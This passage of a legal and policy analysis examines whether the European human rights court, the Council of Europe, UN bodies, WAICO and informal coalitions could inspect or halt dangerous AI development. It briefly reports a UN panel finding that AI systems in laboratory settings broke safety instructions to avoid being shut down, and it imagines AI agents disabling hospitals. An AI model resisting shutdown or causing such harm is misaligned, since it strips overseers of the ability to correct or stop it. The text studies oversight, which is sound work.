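In October 2025 the court ruled on Norway's licenses for oil exploration. It found no violation, but held that a state must properly assess the climate effects of such projects before authorizing production. A similar duty for AI would be valuable but difficult to apply, because most countries do not require a license to train a model, so there is no authorization decision before which the state would have to make an assessment.

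Geography is another obstacle. When six young Portuguese people sued Portugal and 32 other countries over climate change, the court held in 2024 that it could not consider the complaints against the other 32 because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. Someone in Lisbon probably could not use the court to sue the United Kingdom over a model trained in London, and certainly could not use it to sue the United States or China.

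The court can also order interim measures when someone faces an imminent risk of irreparable harm, and it treats those orders as binding on states. It uses them mainly to stop deportations and extraditions. In theory, it could order a government to suspend a training run while a case was pending, but the applicants would need far more specific evidence of imminent danger than outsiders normally have about a company's unreleased model.

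Article 2 is therefore most useful for pressing governments to have rules at all. A minister who ignores a credible warning about a model now takes a legal risk as well as a political one. The court developed this duty by interpreting a treaty that states had already ratified, much as the right to strike developed in the ILO case, and it could extend the duty to AI without a treaty amendment. Each government could still choose its own safety standards, within limits.

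### The Council of Europe and the five functions

| Function | What the Council of Europe can do now | Score | Could implied powers raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Adopt recommendations and sponsor conventions | Moderate | Hardly, since the written powers already cover this |
| Obtaining information | Ask governments about their laws and policies | Weak | Slightly |
| Verifying on site | Visit laboratories only by invitation | None | No |
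| Ordering a halt | Recommend one, or in an extreme case rely on a court order to a state | Very weak | No, though the court could develop the duty to protect life |
| Updating rules quickly | Revise non-binding guidance | Weak | Yes, but only for advice |

The score for standards would rise if the Framework Convention entered into force, because its parties would have binding duties on risk management. The score for information would also rise a little, through national reports and exchanges under Article 25.

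The Council has an underused written power to obtain information. If the Secretary General asks, Article 52 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a state to explain how its law makes the convention's rights effective. According to Forde, Secretaries General used this power in 1999 concerning Chechnya and in 2015 concerning Azerbaijan. Secretary General Alain Berset could ask all 46 members how their law protects life against dangerous AI systems. The answers would show which countries have no such rules, but Article 52 would not entitle him to a company's test results.

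Updating the Framework Convention will be slow, since every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect. The drafters intended this procedure for minor changes and expected states to make major ones through protocols. The Council can more easily revise softer instruments such as HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA is not legally binding, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*.

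Council members have used a treaty to give inspectors powers before. Under a 1987 convention on preventing torture, a committee of independent experts may visit any place where a public authority holds people against their will. The committee must notify the government first, but it doesn't need an invitation. In exceptional circumstances, the government may object to the time or place of a visit on grounds such as national defense or public safety, but it must then discuss with the committee how the visit can go ahead.

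States could add a protocol with similar inspections to the Framework Convention, whose preamble expressly allows for further instruments on specific issues. The protocol would need to cover models that companies use only internally, and it would apply to American laboratories only if the United States ratified it. It would not cover military laboratories as long as its drafters kept to the limit in the Statute.

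## Do the United Nations and its technical agencies hold stronger powers?

The UN Security Council could impose rules on AI that bind every UN member, which no other existing body can do. It could order a country to stop a company from training a model. But any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to almost all the leading AI developers. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can only make recommendations to states on AI. The UN's technical agencies have some stronger powers, but each agency's powers are limited to a single subject.

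### How the Security Council binds states

Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, all UN members agree to "accept and carry out" the Security Council's decisions. The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the Charter. According to the Council's guide to its practice, *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, it must find that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists before it can adopt enforcement measures. It may then impose measures short of force under Article 41, such as trade sanctions, or authorize force under Article 42. Either kind of measure needs votes in favor from nine of the Council's 15 members and no vote against from any of the five permanent members.

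Chapter VII removes two obstacles that other organizations face. Like UNESCO's constitution, the Charter bars intervention in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but it exempts enforcement measures. Under Article 103, members' duties under the Charter also prevail over their duties under other treaties, so a government could not cite a trade agreement protecting the company concerned as grounds for refusing to carry out a Council decision on AI.

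The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has interpreted the term broadly. In 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat, so it could make a similar finding about AI. This would be easiest after a serious incident, for example if AI agents had disabled hospitals in several countries and the government responsible for the developer did nothing. Training AI models in general would be a much weaker basis, because most models do not threaten the peace. The Council would have to identify a dangerous type of system and explain why it is dangerous.

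If the agents came from a company in a country without a veto, the Council could demand that the government suspend the company's work, require all other states to cut off its supply of chips and cloud computing, and send inspectors. The Council has taken comparable measures before. In 2006 it demanded that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment, including research and development, and imposed sanctions when Iran refused. After the 1991 Gulf War, it created a commission to inspect and dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons programs.

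Neither Iran nor Iraq complied fully. Iran kept enriching uranium through several rounds of sanctions. Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years, although it had just lost a war and had accepted inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. A copied AI model would also be much easier to hide than a centrifuge plant.

### General duties on terrorism and weapons

For most of its history, the UN Security Council dealt with particular conflicts. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted *Resolution 1373 (2001)*, which invokes Chapter VII and decides that "all States shall" prevent the financing of terrorism and make it a crime to provide or collect money for it. The resolution has no end date. Many of its provisions came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had joined by then, so the Council imposed duties that most governments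 had not yet accepted.

The Security Council did something similar in April 2004 with resolution 1540, which covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution requires every state to prohibit private groups and individuals from making or acquiring such weapons, and to enforce the ban. States must also secure the materials that go into these weapons and control their export. A committee of Council members collects governments' reports on the steps they have taken. Nearly all UN members have reported at least once, but the committee has no inspectors and visits a country only by invitation.

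Resolution 1540 may already apply to some AI. The "related materials" that states must control include technology that is on national control lists and that someone could use to design a biological weapon. If a government put a model with that ability on its list, it would arguably have to control the model's export. The resolution's ban would cover a terrorist who used the model to make a pathogen, but probably not the company that had trained it for ordinary purposes. Loss of control over an AI system falls outside the resolution unless it leads to one of the weapons the resolution covers.

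### Was the Council made to legislate?

Critics of these resolutions argue that the Charter's drafters created the Council to deal with crises, through temporary measures against particular states. A general rule with no end date looks like a treaty, and states normally choose whether to join a treaty. In 2004, the Council's 15 members made such a rule for all 191 UN member states by adopting resolution 1540. India objected during the debate that the Council was taking on law-making powers the Charter had not given it. Pakistan, then a Council member, had similar doubts but voted in favor.

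Defenders of the resolutions rely first on the Charter's text. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace" and does not require the threat to come from a particular country. Members also consented to Article 25 when they joined the UN. Algeria, another Council member in 2004, accepted that the Charter gives the Council no general mandate to legislate, but defended resolution 1540 as an exceptional response to an urgent gap. The existing weapons treaties dealt mainly with states and much less with terrorists.

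The closest judicial authority concerns the creation of a court, not a general rule. In 1993 the Security Council set up a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, although the Charter does not mention a power to create one. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes in prison camps, argued that the tribunal was unlawful. Its Appeals Chamber rejected this argument in October 1995, holding that the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples, so the Council could choose a tribunal as its means of restoring peace. The judges also held, citing the 1954 opinion on the UN's staff tribunal, that the Council did not need judicial functions of its own to create a court.

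*Tadić* suggests that the Council could create an AI inspectorate once it had found a threat to the peace. It could do so under a broad reading of Article 41, without needing an implied power. The ruling gives less support to general legislation, because the tribunal dealt with one war and the judges wrote that there is "no Parliament in the world community". They also said that the Council's discretion has legal limits. Their conclusion should be treated with some caution because they were ruling on the legality of their own court.

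Practice since 2001 supports the Council's power to impose general duties on states. All 15 members voted for both resolutions, governments changed their laws to comply, and in 2014 the Council imposed more of these duties to stop people from traveling abroad to join terrorist groups. A state would now find it hard to argue that such duties are always unlawful, but it could still object that a permanent licensing system for AI developers goes well beyond what the threat requires.

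No court can annul a Security Council resolution, but courts can make one harder to carry out. In *Kadi* (2008), the European Court of Justice struck down the EU's application of a Council asset freeze to a Saudi businessman because he had been given no fair chance to answer the accusations. An AI company on a Security Council sanctions list could bring a similar case in Europe.

### The veto

The veto matters so much here because two of the countries that hold it, the United States and China, lead AI development. According to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's expert body on the subject, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The Charter requires a party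 to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but this rule does not apply to Chapter VII. Either country could therefore veto a Chapter VII measure against one of its own laboratories.

The Council also struggles to agree on newer subjects. In December 2021, 12 of its members supported a resolution treating climate change as a security issue. Russia vetoed it, even though it set no limits on emissions.

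The Security Council's permanent members can agree when they fear the same threat, as all five feared terrorism in 2001 and 2004. None of them wants a terrorist group to obtain a model that can design a pathogen, so the most plausible Council measure on AI is an extension of resolution 1540 that would require every state to keep such models away from private groups. This would address part of the risk of malicious use but do little about loss of control, because the systems that pose the most danger of this kind are likely to belong to companies that the permanent members want to protect.

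### What the General Assembly can do

The Charter requires the General Assembly to refer to the Security Council any question of peace and security on which "action is necessary". But the Assembly can debate AI, commission studies, create subsidiary bodies and start treaty negotiations, and no single state can block it from doing so.

In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. The Assembly could likewise adopt an AI treaty that was deadlocked in a conference, but it could not make the countries with the largest AI companies join.

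The Assembly can also set up investigations. In December 2016, after vetoes had blocked the Council, it created a body to collect evidence of serious crimes in Syria for use in later trials. Russia argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers by giving a subsidiary body prosecutorial functions that the Assembly itself lacked. The 1954 opinion answers this objection fairly well, because the Assembly had no judicial functions either when it created a staff tribunal. The investigators went ahead, but they had no right to enter Syria and worked for years from material that others gave them. An AI incident body created in this way would also lack a right of entry and have to rely on material from others.

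According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025), governments have kept the decisive role in international work on AI, even in forums that include companies and civil society, and their commitments are mostly non-binding. The two AI bodies that the UN General Assembly has created fit this description.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

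The UN General Assembly established the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, without a vote. Under its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel has 40 experts, with no more than two from any country. They serve for three years in their personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. Their task is to assess "existing research", so they have no right to demand a company's test results or question its staff.

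Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups meet at the Dialogue for up to two days a year. They discuss subjects including safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source models and help for developing countries. The two co-chairs write a summary, but the Dialogue adopts no rules.

The Panel and the Dialogue must both stay within "the non-military domain", a limit that governments tightened during the negotiations. In a June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase only described an earlier agreement on digital policy, the Global Digital Compact. In the United Nations draft of 17 July, it limited the activities of the two bodies themselves, and the Assembly kept that wording.

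The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI left out military AI and autonomous weapons. It also treated the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate insofar as it concerns the military domain. This line is hard to draw, because a model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen could help an army do the same. The General Assembly has no such limit and deals with military AI in separate resolutions.

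The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It was more cautious about biological attacks, writing that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. It also noted that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. An independent summary of the evidence benefits these countries, even though it creates no obligations.

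The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs saw agreement emerging in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes as AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The four areas did not include catastrophic risk, which is unsurprising given how many of the governments attending want access to AI more than limits on it.

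The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Under the 2025 resolution, its co-chairs must also consult governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

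### Three technical agencies

In October 2023 two high-level UN committees asked for a study of which existing UN institutions and rules could apply to AI. In the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), 45 UN bodies identified more than 50 legal and policy instruments that apply to AI or related areas. This generous count includes human rights treaties, copyright rules and voluntary toolkits, and the paper does not classify them by legal effect. UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which have AI programs of their own, led the group that wrote the paper, so its preference for building on existing mandates is unsurprising.

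The WHO inspects vaccine factories, and the UN's aviation and maritime agencies audit how well states apply their standards, but none of the three can legally enforce its findings. National authorities impose the consequences. For example, the United States can bar from its airspace any flight that does not meet international aviation standards.

The ITU's constitution limits it to telecommunications, defined broadly as any transmission of signals, images, sounds or other information by wire, radio or similar systems. Its rules on radio frequencies bind its members, while its technical standards are voluntary. By 2024 it had published over 100 standards on AI and was developing 120 more, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination. Among AI risks, it could most plausibly address attacks on communications networks by AI agents, for instance through standards for identifying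 agents online. It would find it much harder to justify rules on how a company trains a model. Nearly all computing involves sending signals, so if that were enough to bring training within the ITU's field, the field would have no clear boundary. Market forces also may not persuade companies to adopt standards for basic research or for systems far from any sale, according to the white paper, and this would apply to models that companies keep for their own use.

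The WHO has the strongest rule-making power of the three agencies. Under Articles 21 and 22 of the WHO's constitution, the World Health Assembly can adopt regulations on a few listed subjects, including the international spread of disease. These bind every member that does not opt out within a set period. The current health regulations require states to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international health emergency, whatever the event's origin. The WHO could therefore deal with an outbreak of a pathogen designed with AI.

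The WHO's powers are harder to connect to prevention. Article 21 also covers standards for the safety of "biological, pharmaceutical and similar products" in international trade. The drafters were thinking of vaccines and medicines, but on a bold reading the phrase might also cover synthetic DNA, and the WHO could then require sellers to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Any member could opt out of such a rule, and it would not bind the United States, which has left the WHO.

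The IAEA's founding treaty confines it to atomic energy. Its Board of Governors may add new fissionable materials to those the treaty covers, but it could hardly add computer chips. The agency's inspection powers do not transfer to AI either, because they rest on binding agreements with individual states about nuclear material, as the white paper notes. The AI risk the agency could most plausibly address is the failure of a system that helps run a civilian nuclear plant. It could issue safety standards and send expert teams to countries that ask for them. Using AI to control nuclear weapons would be a greater danger, but it lies outside the agency's work on peaceful uses.

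### The calls of November 2026

On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Secretary-General António Guterres, whose term ends in December, called on member states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted states to develop the framework within a year and include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models.

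Xinhua reports that the summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had asked for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. She also wanted governments that buy AI models to have a "kill switch" to cut off access in an emergency.

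The next day, Guterres spoke at an open Security Council debate on conflict resolution and rapid technological change. He asked for common baselines for frontier AI systems and common ways to verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He warned against integrating AI into the control of nuclear weapons and repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. He also said the Council had a special duty to stop competition over technology from destabilizing international peace.

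These requests differ a good deal in who could grant them.

| Request | Who could act | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Discussions on a risk framework | The General Assembly, by majority vote | None on states |
| Independent oversight of advanced models | States, through a treaty | Binds only the states that join |
| The same, for every country | The Security Council, under Chapter VII | Binds all members, subject to the veto |
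| A treaty on autonomous weapons | States, through negotiations | Binds only the states that join |
| A kill switch for purchasing countries | Each government, through its contracts or national law | Binds companies that sell there |

Mottley's kill switch is the only request on this list that a small country could meet without anyone else's vote. Barbados could make it a condition of buying a model, although a large developer might prefer to lose such a small market. The switch would protect Barbados only by cutting off its own access to the model, which could keep running elsewhere.

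The Secretary-General cannot adopt a framework, but under Article 99 of the UN Charter he may bring to the Security Council's attention any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace. Guterres did this over the war in Gaza in December 2023, and the United States vetoed the resulting resolution two days later. A future Secretary-General could use Article 99 for AI, but could not make the Council decide anything.

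The one-year deadline is not binding either, but it fits the General Assembly's calendar, since the consultations around the second Dialogue and the review of the Global Digital Compact both fall in 2027. Governments could use them to agree on a voluntary framework by November. A treaty with independent inspectors would need a separate negotiating mandate, and the Assembly would have to expressly include military AI for the talks to cover it.

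### The Security Council, the General Assembly and the five functions

| Function | Security Council | General Assembly | Could implied powers raise the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Strong in law, if it finds a threat to the peace | Moderate, through recommendations and treaty talks | Hardly |
| Obtaining information | Strong in law, since it can require states to report | Weak, since it relies on voluntary answers | Slightly, for the Assembly |
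| Verifying on site | Strong in law, as in Iraq | Very weak, and only with the state's consent | No |
| Ordering a halt | Strong in law, as with Iran | None, though it may recommend one | No |
| Updating rules quickly | Moderate | Weak, and only for advice | Little need, since both can already delegate |

The Council's scores describe its powers over countries that neither hold a veto nor are protected by a country that does. For the United States and China, its practical score on verification and halts is close to zero. No theory of implied powers would change this, because the Charter already gives the Council enough authority and expressly provides for the veto. Removing the veto would require amending the Charter, and all five permanent members would have to ratify the amendment.

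The Security Council's ability to update its rules is only moderate because its speed depends on agreement among its members. It adopted resolution 1373 within weeks of the September 11 attacks, which shocked all of them. It can also let a committee handle technical changes, as its sanctions committees do when they add names to a list. But these committees normally decide by consensus, so any of the 15 members could block a new safety threshold for AI models.

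## Should existing mandates be stretched or a new body created?

Governments that want more international control over dangerous AI can extend the mandates of existing organizations, create a new one by treaty, or work through informal coalitions. Coalitions can start soonest, and existing organizations already have staff and members. But unless the Security Council acts, a right to inspect a laboratory or order it to halt would almost certainly require a new treaty, and treaties that grant such rights have usually taken a long time.

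### The case for existing bodies

In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions. They warned that such proposals, especially those modeled on organizations founded decades ago, may underestimate how much global governance has changed. States now tend to extend old institutions, and US policy has shifted toward non-binding agreements.

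Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a US think tank, thinks extending old institutions is also the better policy. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil (2023) wrote to the UN's technology envoy that "a single, global AI regulator is unlikely to be effective". Autonomous weapons are a matter for arms control, facial recognition for human rights law, and poor countries' access to AI for development policy. One agency covering all of these would have to manage the competing priorities of every member. Nabil would have working groups identify the risks in each field and then start AI projects inside the UN agencies that already work there. The projects should produce voluntary principles, much as the OECD does.

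In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) reach a similar recommendation for different reasons. They do not object to ambitious institutions in principle, but doubt that states will agree to them. States see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, so they distrust one another's intentions. The institutions that might reduce this distrust are in poor condition, with more members than they were designed for and overlapping mandates. Roberts and colleagues therefore call strengthening existing bodies and coordinating them better "the most desirable and realistic path forward". They expect reforms in one body to encourage reforms in others, and think a loose arrangement suits a technology that changes quickly.

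Their own evidence shows that the starting point is weak. By early 2023, fewer than a quarter of the states that had adopted UNESCO's AI recommendation had worked with UNESCO on its policy tools, and the others faced no consequences. Participation has since grown but is still voluntary.

### The case for a new treaty body

Supporters of a new organization argue that voluntary work spread over many bodies leaves gaps that companies can use. *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, argues that a model trained in California can be in use in Nairobi within seconds, while developers can move to the country with the weakest rules. It adds that states created the IAEA when national regulation could no longer handle nuclear technology, and concludes that "the current moment demands a dedicated institution for artificial intelligence".

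The proposed body would start with a general framework convention and add binding protocols later, so that "obligation can grow incrementally as consensus permits". Standing committees of safety specialists would write technical standards, and a separate facility would evaluate the most advanced models. A council of affected communities, developers and governments would advise the organization. Military AI would need its own treaties.

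Nabil gives three reasons why the nuclear model fits AI badly. Nuclear weapons require reactors and fissile material, whereas AI depends mainly on data, algorithms and expertise. States dominate the nuclear sector, while private companies lead in AI. Governments broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, but they don't agree on which AI risks matter most.

The point about physical materials is weaker than it was in 2023. The UN's Scientific Panel found that the United States and China have most of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers, so inspectors would at least know where to start. Nabil is still right that a finished model is much easier to copy than a stock of uranium. Private ownership is a smaller obstacle than he suggests, because inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention regularly visit commercial chemical plants. The disagreement about risk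 is the most serious of the three, since states are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections for a danger they doubt.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, and 29 states signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai almost a year later. They included China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, with the rest from Africa and Asia, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Neither the United States nor any EU member was among them. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026).

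China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Yicai (第一财经), a Chinese business outlet, reported in *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) that a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said three days later that China was the first to ratify, that WAICO had 38 founding members, and that work to set it up was continuing. "Founding member" therefore means a state that has signed. Since states normally confer powers only by ratifying, WAICO had very little legal authority in November, although it had a name, a seat and many supporters.

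The charter of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its objectives include widening access to AI technologies and services and promoting safe and ethical AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. Guo said the organization would focus on practical cooperation and on building skills in the Global South. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping also presented it as an answer to the Global South's call.

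This is a reasonable answer to a real complaint. 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in China's *Economic Daily*, argues that developing countries are badly underrepresented in AI governance and that cooperation cannot wait. But WAICO's announced priorities are closer to those of a development agency than an inspectorate. The Völkerrechtsblog post uses the same name for a separate, much stronger body of its own design. Unless the actual WAICO agreement expressly grants a right to inspect, the organization could not derive one from the aim of safe AI, just as UNESCO could not derive one from the aim of peace.

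WAICO's relation to the UN is also disputed. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarizing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, calls it a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". But Guterres attended the signing, and Chinese institutions support work inside the UN too. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a mainly Chinese expert group with a co-leader from Cambridge, recommends a system centered on the UN.

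### The case for informal coalitions

A coalition needs no founding treaty. Maas and Villalobos write that clubs such as the G7 "can often move ahead towards policy-setting more quickly" because their members already agree on a good deal. Roberts and colleagues note that few places have the capacity to develop and regulate AI, so an agreement between China, the EU and the United States "may be sufficient for mitigating key risks". Nabil favors UN agencies for other tasks but thinks a joint research center might work better as a project of like-minded countries.

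The best example is the network of national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study how to make them safer. Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link their work, and the network, which does not include China, held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. By then, American, British and Singaporean experts had led a joint test of an open model from Meta, partly to find out why laboratories get different results from the same model.

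Some national AI safety institutes have had access that no international organization has. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US institute examine major new models before release, and the American and British institutes tested models from both companies later that year. No treaty required this. The companies agreed because they wanted the institutes' expertise, the goodwill of two important governments, or both.

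Companies and governments can withdraw what they give voluntarily. The United States dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name in 2025, and the network did the same that December, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The testing continued, but the change showed how much a network without a treaty depends on the priorities of its largest member.

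Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

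### Can reinterpretation produce inspections or a halt?

Supporters of a new treaty have the stronger argument here. In 1992 the IAEA's board could reinterpret safeguards agreements that already admitted inspectors, but regular access to other places still required the Additional Protocol. No leading case has turned a power to advise into a power to inspect or command. The OECD's members could order a halt by unanimous decision, but only by using an express power.

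The advocates of existing bodies do not really dispute this. Nabil wants voluntary principles, and Roberts and his co-authors want better coordination. They disagree with the treaty camp about whether compulsory powers are worth pursuing now. The advocates could also reply that a new treaty does not require a new organization, since states could give inspection rights to an existing body by separate agreement if its founding treaty allows that.

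Informal coalitions avoid the legal question by asking companies for access. When a developer cooperates, an invitation works as well as a legal right of entry and takes much less time to obtain, but this approach fails with the developers that have the most to hide.

### How long does a treaty take?

The IAEA's founding treaty was signed less than three years after President Eisenhower's proposal and entered into force nine months later, although the Völkerrechtsblog post says that it took many years to conclude. Other treaties have taken much longer.

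| Treaty | Proposal or start of work | Opened for signature | In force | Time taken | Must members admit inspectors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | Dec 1953 | Oct 1956 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months | Only under separate agreements |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Dec 1961 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 8 years 3 months | Yes, if they have no nuclear weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | Jan 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years | Yes |
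| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | March 1985 | Sept 1987 | Jan 1989 | 3 years 9 months | No |
| WHO tobacco convention | May 1996 | June 2003 | Feb 2005 | 8 years 9 months | No |
| New START, on US and Russian nuclear arms | April 2009 | April 2010 | Feb 2011 | 1 year 10 months | Yes |
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | Oct 2013 | June 2015 | Dec 2015 | 2 years 2 months | No |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Sept 2019 | Sept 2024 | Not yet | Over 7 years so far | No |
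| WAICO agreement | July 2025 | July 2026 | Still being set up in Nov 2026 | Over 1 year so far | No such duty announced |

The starting dates involve some judgment, because diplomats often discuss an idea for years before anyone formally proposes it. For example, chemical weapons had been on the agenda in Geneva since the late 1960s, but negotiators set up a working group only in 1980.

If governments had proposed an AI treaty in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, it would have entered into force in mid-2026 at the pace of the IAEA Statute, but would not enter into force until late 2039 at the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

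The quick treaties mostly required less of their members. Two of them created organizations without obliging any member to accept inspectors, and the Montreal Protocol regulated chemicals that a small number of companies made. The large treaties with compulsory inspections took eight and 17 years. New START was quick despite including inspections, but it had only two parties, and Washington and Moscow had been inspecting each other's missile bases since 1988. The United States and China have no comparable experience inspecting each other's AI laboratories, so a first agreement between them would probably take longer.

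Amending an existing instrument can take almost as long as creating a new body. The World Health Assembly ordered a general revision of its health regulations in May 2022 and adopted the changes in June 2024, and they took effect in September 2025. The process took three years and four months, only slightly less than founding the IAEA, even though the WHO can bind members that do not opt out. The United States opted out of the changes. By contrast, the AI safety institutes first met about six months after an agreement in Seoul.

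Working through existing bodies is faster than negotiating a new treaty only when those bodies give advice or use powers they already have. Supporters of a treaty can add that its delay happens only once. If the treaty lets an organ revise technical rules, later changes may be quick.

### Would the United States and China join?

An organization can exist without either country's approval, but one that included neither would miss almost all the leading developers. Their recent choices make a single forum seem less likely.

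The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI, at a British summit in November 2023. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement and the United States refused. The United States helped found the network of safety institutes, which China has not joined, and China founded WAICO without the United States. Neither signed the Paris Call. The two have therefore agreed on a multilateral text about the dangers of the most advanced models only at an informal meeting, and they have not done so recently.

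China may also make access to advanced chips a condition of joining a safety treaty. Washington will not agree to that, because it would have to give up export controls it adopted precisely to slow Chinese AI. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that US export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation, as Roberts and colleagues recount. The World Internet Conference report makes the same complaint about export controls and "technological blockades".

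Supporters of a new treaty can take some encouragement from the IAEA, which the United States and the Soviet Union both joined in 1957, in the middle of the Cold War. However, the two countries had little to lose because inspectors would not be examining their weapons, whereas an AI safety body would have to inspect the strongest powers first.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent on this point. The United States and China both ratified it in the last week before it took effect, and both admit inspectors to private plants. Both had reason to hurry, because late members risked having no say in the new organization's early decisions. But the US Senate insisted that no sample taken in the country could go abroad for analysis, and Congress let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A similar exception for AI models could exempt the most important laboratories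 from inspection.

WAICO might gain Western members even if the United States stays out. In 2015 Britain joined the Chinese-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank against American wishes, and Germany and France followed. But the bank offered contracts and influence over lending, and WAICO's benefits for rich countries are less obvious.

### Overlapping bodies and forum shopping

In forum shopping, a state chooses the organization whose rules or membership suit it best. Critics of the present arrangement fear that states will do this to avoid strict commitments while claiming to cooperate.

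Cybercrime shows how this can happen. The Council of Europe opened a convention on cybercrime for signature in 2001, and dozens of countries outside Europe joined. Others refused, partly because they had not helped to write it. Russia led a campaign for a UN treaty instead, and the General Assembly adopted one in December 2024. Human rights groups objected that the new treaty had weaker safeguards and covered a much wider range of crimes. Supporters replied, with some justification, that a global problem needed a text that every country could help to negotiate. A government can now choose between two sets of obligations.

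Overlap can also be useful. The OECD's definition of an AI system spread to EU law and the Council of Europe's convention because several bodies were working on the same subject and one had finished a usable text. Roberts and colleagues sensibly point out that talks on autonomous weapons and a technical committee on business risk management can proceed separately without much harm, whereas competing sets of AI principles have confused those who are supposed to follow them.

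Forum shopping does limited damage to AI safety today because no forum imposes a strict duty that a state would want to escape. A state that chooses WAICO over the Paris Call is mainly choosing which partners to work with. The danger grows once one body adopts burdensome rules. If a treaty required outside tests before training, for example, a country that wanted to attract developers could instead join a rival organization with a milder code and say that it already took part in international safety work. Creating more forums therefore does little harm now, but could do more once a strict treaty is ready.

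### The mixed path

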